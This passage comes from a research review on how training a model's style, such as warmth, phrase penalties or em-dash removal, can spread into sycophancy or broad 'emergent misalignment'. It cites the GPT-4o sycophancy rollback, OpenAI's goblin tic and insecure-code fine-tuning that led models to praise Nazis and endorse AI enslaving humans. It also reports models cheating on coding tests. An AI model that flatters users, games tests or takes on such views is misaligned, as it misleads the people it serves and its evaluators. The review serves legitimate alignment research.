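In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues reduced the mismatch by using 4,803 training questions similar to those in the tests. GPT-4o wrote the training answers, either all in a warm tone or in tones suited to the subject, such as direct for maths, firm for mistaken claims and warm for emotional support. Uniform warmth now changed accuracy on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA by no more than 3 points in any model. But scores on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, fell by 9 to 23 points. The models trained on varied tones scored 7 to 29 points higher on MASK than the uniformly warm ones. The smaller differences could be chance, since there were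 only 125 questions, but the pattern suggests that constant warmth can make a model less honest under pressure even when its factual accuracy barely changes.

These researchers also added emotional sentences to the questions for two of the models. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 1 to 5 points, but hardly more in the warm versions than in the untrained ones. This does not reproduce the strong effect of sadness in the earlier study, although the figures average over sad, angry, happy and desperate users, and the questions contained no false beliefs.

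The prompting tests fit the earlier findings better. Llama-8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 74% with a prompt that asked for plain, direct answers, 58% with the original study's warm prompt, and 80% with a prompt that asked for warmth only on emotional subjects. For GPT-4o-mini, the original warm prompt lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 73% to 62%, while the selective prompt gave 75%. Part of the TriviaQA drop may come from the marking, which required an exact match and could reject a correct answer that was worded differently.

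### A reward for empathy

Shi and colleagues also tested a reward for tone, which is closer to an output-level penalty than imitation is. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to respond to people describing emotional situations. The reward was based mainly on another model's empathy score for each response, with smaller terms for quality and excessive length.

After 500 steps of training with an empathy reward, the model's empathy score on a set of counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29%, and honesty on MASK fell from 26% to 20%. GSM8K didn't change, and MedQA rose slightly. The losses resemble those from warmth training, but there was only one run and no control model trained on the same prompts without the reward, so it's unclear whether the reward caused them.

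### Can a model be warm without being agreeable?

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn to combine warmth with agreement from human text, because people often soften hard truths to protect a relationship. They also suggest that human raters may reward warmth over correctness during preference training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among a model's high-reward responses. As in the earlier example with hedges, a reward for warmth would increase agreement if the model's warm responses agreed with users more often than its other responses did.

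Researchers have tried to separate warmth from sycophancy by *steering*, which adds a vector to a model's hidden representations while it generates text and leaves its weights unchanged. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 2 7B towards warmth, away from sycophancy, or both. The table gives the model's scores out of 100 for each trait.

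| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Towards warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Away from sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Both, with ordinary vectors | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, with separated vectors | 51.5 | 42.0–43.0 |

Adding warmth didn't increase sycophancy, but the model was already highly sycophantic, so this is weak evidence that it can't. Reducing sycophancy more than halved warmth. The vectors for warmth and sycophancy point in similar directions, so pushing against one also pushes against the other. To correct for this, Ogasawara and colleagues changed the coordinates so that each trait could move without moving the other. This recovered about a third of the warmth lost with ordinary vectors, so the traits were partly separable, but the model was still much colder than before.

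Steering a model against sycophancy can also make it less likely to agree when the user is right. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), steering cut agreement with correct factual claims by 20%, including the claim that the Earth is round. A penalty on agreeable language might do the same if it applied whether or not the user was right.

Research on a larger model provides more direct evidence of a link between warmth and agreement. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found patterns inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotions and affect how often it is sycophantic, though they stress that this doesn't mean the model feels anything. Strengthening the patterns for "happy", "loving" and "calm" made the model agree with inaccurate statements, according to The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us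 about emotions*. Suppressing such positive patterns reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher, as *The geometry of yes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that the "loving" pattern also becomes active when a user writes "Everything is just terrible right now". This could help explain why some warm models became less accurate when users expressed sadness, but none of these studies tested whether warmth training strengthens the pattern.

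If emotion-related patterns inside a model lead it to agree with users' mistakes, penalising warm words may not stop it. Anthropic warns that training a model to suppress emotional expression could leave the underlying patterns in place and teach the model to mask them. In its coding tests, strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model cheat more, sometimes with no sign of emotion in the text. A model trained not to sound warm might likewise keep agreeing, but in a neutral tone, though Anthropic did not test a penalty on tone.

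## Can a reward for style in one setting spread to others?

OpenAI rewarded a playful style only when ChatGPT was using its "Nerdy" personality, but the mentions of goblins that came with that style also appeared in ordinary conversations. This is the best-documented case of a trained style spreading in a released product. A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so imperfect training can spread a habit beyond the setting where it was rewarded.

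### How OpenAI traced the goblins

In November 2025, users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for those words to be included. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A rare word can rise that much and still be rare, and OpenAI wasn't especially worried at the time.

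GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more, and this time OpenAI looked at where the mentions came from. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, which added instructions to the prompt. The instructions for the Nerdy personality included "You must undercut pretension through playful use of language." Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response mentioned "goblin" about 78 times as often as a response without that personality.

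A prompt that asks for playful language might make a model mention goblins without any effect from training, so OpenAI examined the rewards. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other responses to the same task. If the words had no connection with the score, we would expect a figure near 50%.

The responses that mentioned creatures may also have been more playful in other ways, so the reward may have favoured the playfulness rather than the word "goblin" itself. Replacing each "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the response again would help tell these apart, but OpenAI's account doesn't describe such a test. The difference matters little for what the model learns, because a method such as GRPO would reinforce the word even if it only happened to appear in a good joke.

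The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. In an invented example, mentions might triple from 30 to 90 per 10,000 responses with the prompt, and from 1 to 3 without it. Mentions would still be far more common in the Nerdy personality, which fits the uneven figures from ChatGPT.

We would expect equal proportions if training changed the word's logit by about the same amount in both settings. Adding 1.1 to the logit of a rare word roughly triples its probability, whatever that probability was before. By this measure, the change was almost as large without the Nerdy prompt as with it.

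### How the habit reached the next model

Developers often use responses from one model as training examples for another. OpenAI describes a loop that starts when a reward for playful style favours some responses that contain a tic. The tic becomes more common in the model's responses, some of those responses become SFT data, and a model trained to imitate them produces the tic more readily. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

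Training a model on saved responses can also separate a habit from the setting in which it was rewarded. In reinforcement learning, the Nerdy reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt. If a developer trains the next model on a response written under that prompt but leaves the prompt out, the model learns any goblin in it as part of an ordinary answer. OpenAI doesn't say whether its training examples kept the prompt.

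A model that imitates text with a goblin in 1% of responses should end up near 1%, and mixing in human writing would lower that. For the habit to grow, something has to favour it in each round, such as the same reward applied again or the way developers choose examples. If responses with goblins are twice as likely as others to be selected, their share of the examples rises from 1% to about 2%.

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses out of the comparison. The examples mentioning these creatures in GPT-5.5's SFT data are a likely cause. But GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the source of the habit, so the Nerdy reward may also have affected it directly. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have had to train one copy without the creature examples and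 another without the reward.

### Removing the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. This removed a prompt but did not retrain the model, so the habit could remain in the weights. OpenAI also dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, which addressed the causes, but only for later models.

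For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI had to rely on an instruction, which appeared twice in the prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction told the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons "or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant. This ban is much broader than the habit. A data filter can also be too broad, and one that removed every mention of frogs would have removed mostly legitimate uses. OpenAI's account ends before the release of any model trained with the new data and rewards, so it doesn't show how well those remedies worked.

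### How strong is the evidence?

The comparison during training is the most convincing evidence, because it shows the habit growing in responses that the Nerdy reward never scored. But another reward could have encouraged creature words in both settings. OpenAI says the Nerdy reward stood out in its audit, which makes that explanation less likely, but there was no control model to rule it out. The company also says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

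This account of the goblins comes from OpenAI, the model's developer, and outsiders can't inspect the rewards and training data it is based on. OpenAI had little obvious reason to invent something so embarrassing, but it chose which findings to publish.

The OpenAI case also involved a reward, and it shows the spread of a verbal habit. Frequent goblin metaphors don't mean that a model has become less honest or acquired different values. OpenAI didn't report whether the same training changed the model's accuracy or its willingness to disagree with users.

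### Could a penalty spread by the same route?

Under GRPO, a reward and a penalty can give the same training signal, so a penalty could in principle spread as a reward does. Suppose a developer penalises "I think" only in answers to customers. Several conditions would have to hold for the phrase to disappear elsewhere in the same way the goblins spread.

For the effect to spread, the model must already write "I think" to customers fairly often, or there will be nothing to penalise. It must also represent customer answers and other text similarly enough that lowering the phrase's logit in customer answers lowers it elsewhere too. The goblin case suggests that a different prompt may not be enough to prevent this spread.

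For the loss of hedging to reach the next model, the developer must then train that model on the penalised model's answers, and those answers must include places where the new model would otherwise have hedged. An example containing "goblin" teaches the model to write the word, but a missing hedge teaches it something only where a hedge was likely, such as in the answer to a difficult question. Training on that answer makes the model more likely to open plainly and less likely to write "I think". A thousand unhedged answers to simple sums would teach it little about when to express doubt. The loss also won't carry over if the developer corrects it, for example by adding human-written answers that hedge where they should.

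If the effect of a penalty spread this way, it would be harder to trace than the effect of a reward. OpenAI could search its data for "goblin", but a developer can't search for the places where "I think" is missing. They would have to compare how often the model hedges in answers to similar questions before and after the penalty. Any stock phrase the model started using instead would be easier to find, because it would appear in the text.

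### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of a more serious change in behaviour. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version the next day.

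OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. It explains that users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and that the changes together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer one point more than a flattering one, while the ratings reward gives the flattering answer 1.5 points more. The flattering answer then scores half a point higher overall, even though the main reward hasn't changed.

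A length penalty could upset the balance in the same way if flattering answers tend to be shorter.

The GPT-4o case is closer to correlated change than to spread, because users' ratings favoured agreement directly and OpenAI doesn't describe a reward in one setting changing behaviour in another. The causal evidence is also weaker than in the goblin case, because OpenAI had combined several changes that looked beneficial individually, and its early assessment was that each may have contributed.

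The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests before its release, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the model anyway.

### Em dashes in 2026

Developers have also been reducing their models' use of em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's fix around the launch of GPT-5.1 only let users tell ChatGPT to avoid the dash. Gizmodo pointed out that the default style stayed the same.

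*Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments*, a blog post about one programmer's logs, describes a session that switched from Anthropic's Claude Fable to Claude Opus 5. Fable had written 11 em dashes in code comments. Opus 5 then wrote 36 double hyphens, without being told to change. In chat, however, the programmer saw as many em dashes as ever. The post suggests that Anthropic may have changed something in its training for coding. If so, the change in style didn't spread beyond coding, unlike the goblins, though one person's logs can't establish the cause.

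Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, nearly stopped using em dashes elsewhere too. *AI Tells* (2026), a study by the digital marketing agency Graphite, compared articles by several models with human articles on 9,974 topics. The test site Arena analysed chat answers, and the Chinese news site IT之家 reported its figures in *AI写作特征减少* (2026). The table combines the two analyses and takes some of Graphite's figures from Franzen's *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (2026).

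| Measure | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per 1,000 words, articles | 2.92 | 0.015 |
| Expressions used at least twice as often as by people, articles | 2,666 | 2,548 |
| Em dashes per 1,000 words, chat | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words, chat | 6.10 | 1.64 |
| Words per sentence, chat | 12.14 | 10.03 |
| Words per answer, chat | 453 | 481 |

In articles, em dash use fell well below the human rate, but the number of overused expressions fell by only 4%. Some were newly overused, such as "can help you", which Opus 5.5 wrote eight times as often as Opus 5, and "is especially helpful", which it wrote 12 times as often. In chat, semicolons also became rarer, so they didn't replace the dashes. The shorter sentences suggest that Opus 5.5 often uses a full stop where Opus 5 would have used a dash.

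*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), the first version of Graphite's study, found a similar contrast in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model used em dashes 88% less often than people did, but its rate of saying what things are not was 12 times as high.

Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. The testing company Artificial Analysis asked it 900 questions without a system prompt, and the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported the results in *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026). Em dashes fell from 6.4 per answer in Fable 5.1 to about one in every 20 answers. The answers were also 43% shorter, but at Fable 5.1's rate per word they would still have averaged more than three dashes each.

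Fable 5.2 became more direct, but its rank for informativeness fell from the 96th percentile to the 47th. It had an estimated 25% chance of being judged more natural than Fable 5.1. But Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says testers found that the new models communicated more clearly. Both findings could be true, because a clear answer can leave out useful detail.

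These records show what changed between releases, but with no known penalty or control, they don't show that removing em dashes made the answers less informative. The shorter length is a more obvious explanation, and the two models may differ in many other ways. Anthropic hadn't explained the drop in em dashes by late November, and Druck guessed that developers were targeting well-known habits.

*Qwen3-4B with the AI writing tics trained out* (Kannike, 2026) describes an independent developer's deliberate attempt, on a much smaller scale, to remove a model's writing habits. Kannike trained a small open model on 161 answers, apparently by imitation. On 40 new prompts, em dashes fell from 20.5 per 1,000 words to zero. A weighted count of em dashes, lists of three and other habits fell from 121 per 1,000 words to 12.5. The model still answered all 30 factual questions in a short test correctly,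 but it continued to invent names and places.

An earlier version scored even better on the count, at 9.9, but it wrote badly. It produced opinion pieces that took no position, made up studies, and joined sentence after sentence with ", which". Kannike fixed this by adding a filter that checked whether each answer did what the prompt asked.

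## Can a narrow rule about outputs change a model's general character?

The goblin mentions in OpenAI's models spread from one setting to others, but they remained a verbal habit. A bolder hypothesis is that a narrow rule can change what kind of speaker a model resembles, and so cause a character shift, a change in the model's general manner or values.

### How a rule could imply a kind of speaker

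During pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of writer, from patient teachers to con artists. Later training makes it answer as one character, a helpful assistant. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) summarises a theory called the *persona selection model*. According to this theory, further training can change that character's traits, and the change then appears in every kind of conversation.

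A comment on the forum post *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* compares this process to updating beliefs on evidence. In this comparison, the model is a mixture of characters, and each training example raises the weight of those who would plausibly have written it. In the invented example below, the model starts with three characters and is trained on ten answers that don't contain "I think", to questions where a careful speaker would have used the phrase half the time.

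| Character | Weight before | Chance of leaving out "I think" | Weight after ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 98% | 0.5 | 4.6% |
| Careful, but avoids "I think" | 1% | 1 | 47.7% |
| Overconfident | 1% | 1 | 47.7% |

The ten answers fit a local rule and an overconfident character equally well, but other details in them can favour one over the other. If one of the ten also contains "probably", and the overconfident character is a tenth as likely as the rule-follower to write that answer, the character's final weight falls to about 8%. Penalising only "I think" leaves "probably" in place as evidence for the local rule, while penalising every expression of doubt removes that evidence.

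Anthropic makes a similar argument for relying on few rigid rules in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. The company warns that teaching Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might lead Claude to see itself as an entity that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person", a trait that could do harm in other situations.

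Askell and Carlsmith present this risk as Anthropic's current understanding and report no experiment, so their account explains a design choice but isn't evidence that the effect occurs. They accept that clear rules make a model more predictable and violations easier to spot, and they keep a few rules for cases where mistakes would be very serious. Their example is a rule that sometimes works against the user. A ban on an overused phrase rarely does, so the argument applies less strongly to it than to a ban on admitting doubt.

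### What insecure code did to GPT-4o

The best evidence that narrow training can change a model's general behaviour comes from training on harmful examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave violent advice, praised Nazi ideology and asserted that AIs should enslave humans. On eight questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before training.

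The team had first reported this effect in 2025 in *Emergent Misalignment*, which named it. The effect is clearest on the eight questions. The rate was 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had chosen before seeing any results.

The experiment's controls make the result relevant to the persona hypothesis. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and training on the same insecure code mostly didn't either when the user had asked for the flaws, for example to teach a security class. A helpful assistant would write flawed code for a teacher but wouldn't slip it into a customer's program. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters, as well as their content.

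Even training on lists of numbers can have a similar effect. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and had it continue number sequences, and it often used numbers such as 666 and 911. They then trained GPT-4o on the sequences without the instruction. The trained model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, most often when the question's format resembled the training data. Training on sequences from a model without the evil instruction had almost no effect.

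### Looking for the persona inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o's hidden representations before and after training on bad advice. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which broke these representations down into about 2.1 million simpler features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

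In another experiment, closer to an output-level penalty, they trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. The model had no bad answers to imitate, only a score for each response it wrote, and it still became misaligned on unrelated questions. Its chain of thought sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". A score alone can therefore cause a broad change, although this score depended on whether the answer was wrong, not on how it was worded.

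The change can also be easy to undo. One model became misaligned after training on insecure code, and training it on about 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment completely.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for such a persona in a model before any harmful training. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the responses were identical, any difference in the model's hidden representations of them came from the description of the speaker. These differences lay in similar directions across four unrelated subjects.

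Nadaf then intervened on those directions. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful examples produced 27.7% misaligned answers. Removing the persona directions from the hidden representations throughout training reduced this to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training examples, so the method can't yet prevent the broader misalignment while keeping that behaviour.

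Nadaf compared the persona directions with directions that represent writing style, such as formal or casual. About 82% of the persona directions lay outside the style directions, but the remaining overlap was over 100 times what chance would produce. Training a style might therefore shift the persona a little, though Nadaf didn't test this.

### Evidence about a speaker, or a by-product of training?

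Nadaf contrasts two explanations of emergent misalignment. On the *inference* account, the training examples serve as evidence about who wrote them, as in the table above. On the *accumulation* account, the updates that help with the narrow task incidentally affect unrelated behaviour. Overlapping hidden representations caused the same kind of spread in the earlier example with "probably", and it can happen without the model inferring a character.

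One of Nadaf's results favours the inference account. Spreading a fixed number of bad examples across four subjects caused more misalignment than the accumulation account could explain. This makes sense if the examples are evidence, because you can infer more about an adviser from bad advice on four subjects than from the same amount on one.

But all these results come from a single model, in which the original contrast between insecure code and teaching examples did not reappear. Versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and versions trained on the same code with an educational purpose did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Nadaf found the expected difference only in a finer measure of how the first training step would change the probabilities of misaligned and aligned answers.

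Training may also favour a broad change because it is easier to learn. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn to misbehave on the narrow task alone, but that misbehaving generally is a more stable and efficient solution. This may not hold for a banned phrase, because avoiding "I think" may need little more than a lower logit for a few words, whereas giving bad medical advice while staying trustworthy on everything else requires a model to keep two kinds of behaviour separate.

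### How common is the effect?

Many models do not develop emergent misalignment when trained on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They trained each one on secure and on insecure code, with two random seeds, and counted the effect only if the insecure version was significantly worse. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) showed it with both seeds, and three others showed it with one. Other training material can still affect smaller models, since Nadaf's had 14 billion parameters.

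The models that became misaligned also did so late, having learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared. In DeepSeek-V3.1, that checkpoint was step 8 of 40. Stopping there would have kept nearly all of the trained skill and avoided the misalignment. Similarly, in the Antislop experiments on overused phrases, most of the damage came from the last few percentage points of suppression.

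Betley and colleagues were less optimistic about stopping early. In their runs with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, performance on the coding task was still improving after misalignment had begun to grow. The disagreement may be mainly about how much lost skill is acceptable. In two of Schreiber and Goldstein's seven cases, stopping in time would have left the model with only 75% or 87% of the skill.

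Other work casts doubt on the idea of a single misaligned persona. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of harmful material. Among the versions that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned AI systems. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that training may also damage a model's ability to keep different characters distinct, in which case the change is not only a switch from one character to another.

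The form of the training data matters too. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. Training on the human-written documents they linked to these features didn't reliably cause misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers based on the same documents did. A model may be more likely to change character when the examples show the assistant speaking.

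### Swearing, odd tastes and toilet humour

Experiments with mild material are a closer comparison to a phrase penalty than experiments with insecure code, because penalising a phrase doesn't train a model to harm anyone. All the experiments with mild material trained models to imitate examples.

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* comes closest to testing a pure change of style. One model explained topics from Wikipedia, and another rewrote the explanations with frequent swearing while keeping the facts. Two AI models checked the rewrites for other changes, such as hostility towards the reader, and about 2,000 examples remained after this filtering. After training on these, Llama-3.1-8B swore when asked the questions from the insecure-code study, and an AI judge rated many of its answers as misaligned.

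The experimenter read the 75 answers with the worst ratings and considered only 10 of them clearly malicious. A control model trained on the original explanations gave no malicious answers. Most of the other 65 low-rated answers were rude, selfish or politically radical but harmless, and some were incoherent. When asked for one wish, for example, the model answered that it would like a body so that it could see the things it had read about. The answers suited a person who swears a lot, and even the harmful ones sounded more like an unpleasant human than a cartoon villain. The judge had also given harmless answers worse ratings for swearing, even when told to ignore it. An automated test could therefore report a change in character when mainly the style has changed.

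Training on harmless opinions can have a stronger effect. Woodruff's *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* reports that GPT-4.1, after training to express unpopular tastes in music, architecture and other arts, gave misaligned answers to 15.9% of the questions from the insecure-code study. Training on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, had notably less effect, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-32B. Woodruff chose the unpopular tastes because misaligned models tend to express them, so they may be unusually good evidence of a bad character, and other odd tastes might have less effect.

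*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* describes an informal test in which a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, was trained on 200 correct answers with a toilet theme, such as "Dog poo" for something one might find on a pavement. The model occasionally gave harmful advice, including a suggestion to mix household cleaning products. It gave harmful advice more often than a control model trained on ordinary answers to the same questions.

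Part of that difference may come from how unfamiliar the answers were. At the start of training, the loss was about twice as high for the lavatorial answers as for the ordinary ones, so training had to change the model more. A commenter then tried answers rewritten in mystical language, including one that described a farmer as "consciousness fertilizing itself as earth". The starting loss was even higher, but the model became less misaligned than with the lavatorial answers, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't seem to explain the result. Another commenter, from the team that discovered emergent misalignment, warned that even harmless fine-tuning can produce 1% to 2% misaligned answers on these questions.

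### Flattery spreads further than bad advice

A trait doesn't have to be harmful to spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give either unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject. They then measured the same trait in other subjects. Across models and training settings, the two rates followed approximately

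$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{rate elsewhere}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{rate in the trained subject})$$

where Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.5 for medical advice and home repairs. If 50% of the model's medical answers are unsafe, about 31% of its repair answers will be too. If the medical rate rises to 84%, the repair rate rises to 50%.

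For sycophancy, α was close to 0 and β close to 1, so a model that learned to flatter people in 60% of its legal answers would do so in about 60% of its financial answers. Changing the learning rate or the length of training only moved models along the same line, so neither change could limit the spread without also weakening the trained behaviour. Training only the last few layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice, but not of sycophancy.

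This is strong evidence that a manner of speaking can generalise across subjects. It isn't evidence of a character shift, because Mukherjee and colleagues only looked for the same trait in new contexts. The warmth study also looked for changes in other traits. Its models made more mistakes, but they refused harmful requests about as often as before.

### Rewarding good behaviour

If training can select a bad character, it might also select a better one. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with reinforcement learning. They wrote realistic conversations that called for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness or openness to correction, and rewarded responses that met criteria specific to each conversation. In one, a user asked whether a medical study the model had cited was real, and a good response had to withdraw the claim and avoid inventing another source.

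These conversations made up only 5% of the training data. A control model was trained with the same amount of computing power on ordinary data alone. The model trained with the new conversations scored higher than the control on 44 of 53 tests of safety, honesty and health advice. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It did significantly better, in the statistical sense, on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

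In another run, all the new conversations were about health. The model still did better than the control on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, where a model can pass only by cheating, its score for honest behaviour rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

The researchers also kept the original mix of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, and the improvement disappeared on all ten tests they checked. This shows that rewarding the traits caused the broad change.

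As a side effect, the training raised refusals in everyday chats from 1.5% to 2.7%. The model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only questions that both models had answered, so the extra refusals don't explain the gains.

These rewards depended on whether a response showed good judgement in its situation. A length or phrase penalty ignores the situation, so the study can't show that such a penalty would change a model's character. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tests may depend on the same underlying honesty they trained. Some of the apparent generalisation from health to coding may therefore be the same trait measured in both settings.

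### Naming the unwanted trait during training

If a model changes character because its training examples suggest a certain kind of speaker, the developer can supply another explanation for them. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You are an AI assistant that deliberately provides harmful, risky, and dangerous advice." A helpful assistant might follow that instruction, so the harmful examples are weaker evidence of the assistant's character. The developer removes the instruction before using the model. The teaching examples in the insecure-code study worked in much the same way.

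O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested whether inoculation can suppress misconduct while still letting a model learn a style. They took risky financial, medical and sporting advice and had it rewritten in German, in capital letters, in Shakespearean English or as poetry. Before training a 120-billion-parameter model on these examples, they trained it on documents explaining a word they had invented for a special mode in which AI systems may misbehave. They then stated in the prompts for the risky examples that the model was in this mode.

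Without the invented word in the prompt, 17% of the model's answers on broad tests were misaligned, compared with 41% for a model trained with the same prompts but without the explanatory documents. The trained styles still carried over to new questions, so the method did not block everything the model learned in the special mode. Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced broad misalignment by a similar amount and preserved capital letters and poetry better.

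Documents that did not name the misconduct, such as those about a mode in which the model relates everything to baking, also reduced misalignment, though by less. The boundary was also imperfect, since telling the finished model that it was "in quarantine mode", without using the invented word, raised misalignment on the broad tests from 17% to 37%.

A developer who wants plain answers without overconfidence could try something similar by prompting the model to be overconfident while training it with the phrase penalty. The model might then keep the plain wording without the false certainty once the prompt is removed. These traits may be harder to separate than German and bad advice, because plain wording is one way a speaker sounds certain. O'Brien and colleagues did not test a pair of traits this closely linked.

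### From harmful content to a banned phrase

The experiments with insecure code and bad advice show that narrow training, including training on only a score, can change behaviour far outside its subject. They don't show how often or how strongly a phrase ban would do so. The harmful examples numbered in the thousands, and a good assistant would almost never write them, whereas any assistant might leave "I think" out of an answer, so its absence is weak evidence of a different character.

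In the experiments with mild material, training on swearing mostly produced a model that swore and expressed the attitudes that go with it. By analogy, if penalising hedging changed a model's character, the model would be more likely to become self-assured or dismissive than malicious. The risk of such a change should be greatest when a rule forces answers that an honest speaker would avoid, such as a confident reply to a question the model can't answer. These are predictions, because none of the experiments penalised a phrase and then measured the model's character.

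## Why do standard tests miss side effects, and what would catch them?

Developers usually test a correction to a reward before training on it by scoring a fixed set of responses, often written by other models. They check whether the reward still favours long answers and still picks the better answer in each pair. Training then produces a policy that writes responses that differ from the ones tested. Lamparth and colleagues call this mismatch the *measurement-versus-optimization gap* and argue that it hides side effects.

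Some corrections pass the check almost automatically. Suppose a developer fits an equation to a reward model's scores on 1,000 stored answers and finds that the score rises by 0.5 points per 100 tokens when other features are equal. Subtracting 0.5 points per 100 tokens makes that slope zero on the stored answers, because the developer calculated the correction from those same answers. The slopes for confidence and flattery stay the same, so the check shows no side effects. But if the model in training tends to sound surer in its short answers, training on the corrected reward will make it sound surer.

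### How a correction can turn out

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result by comparing the best policy under the original reward with the best policy under the corrected one. They check whether true quality changed on average and whether any untargeted surface feature changed.

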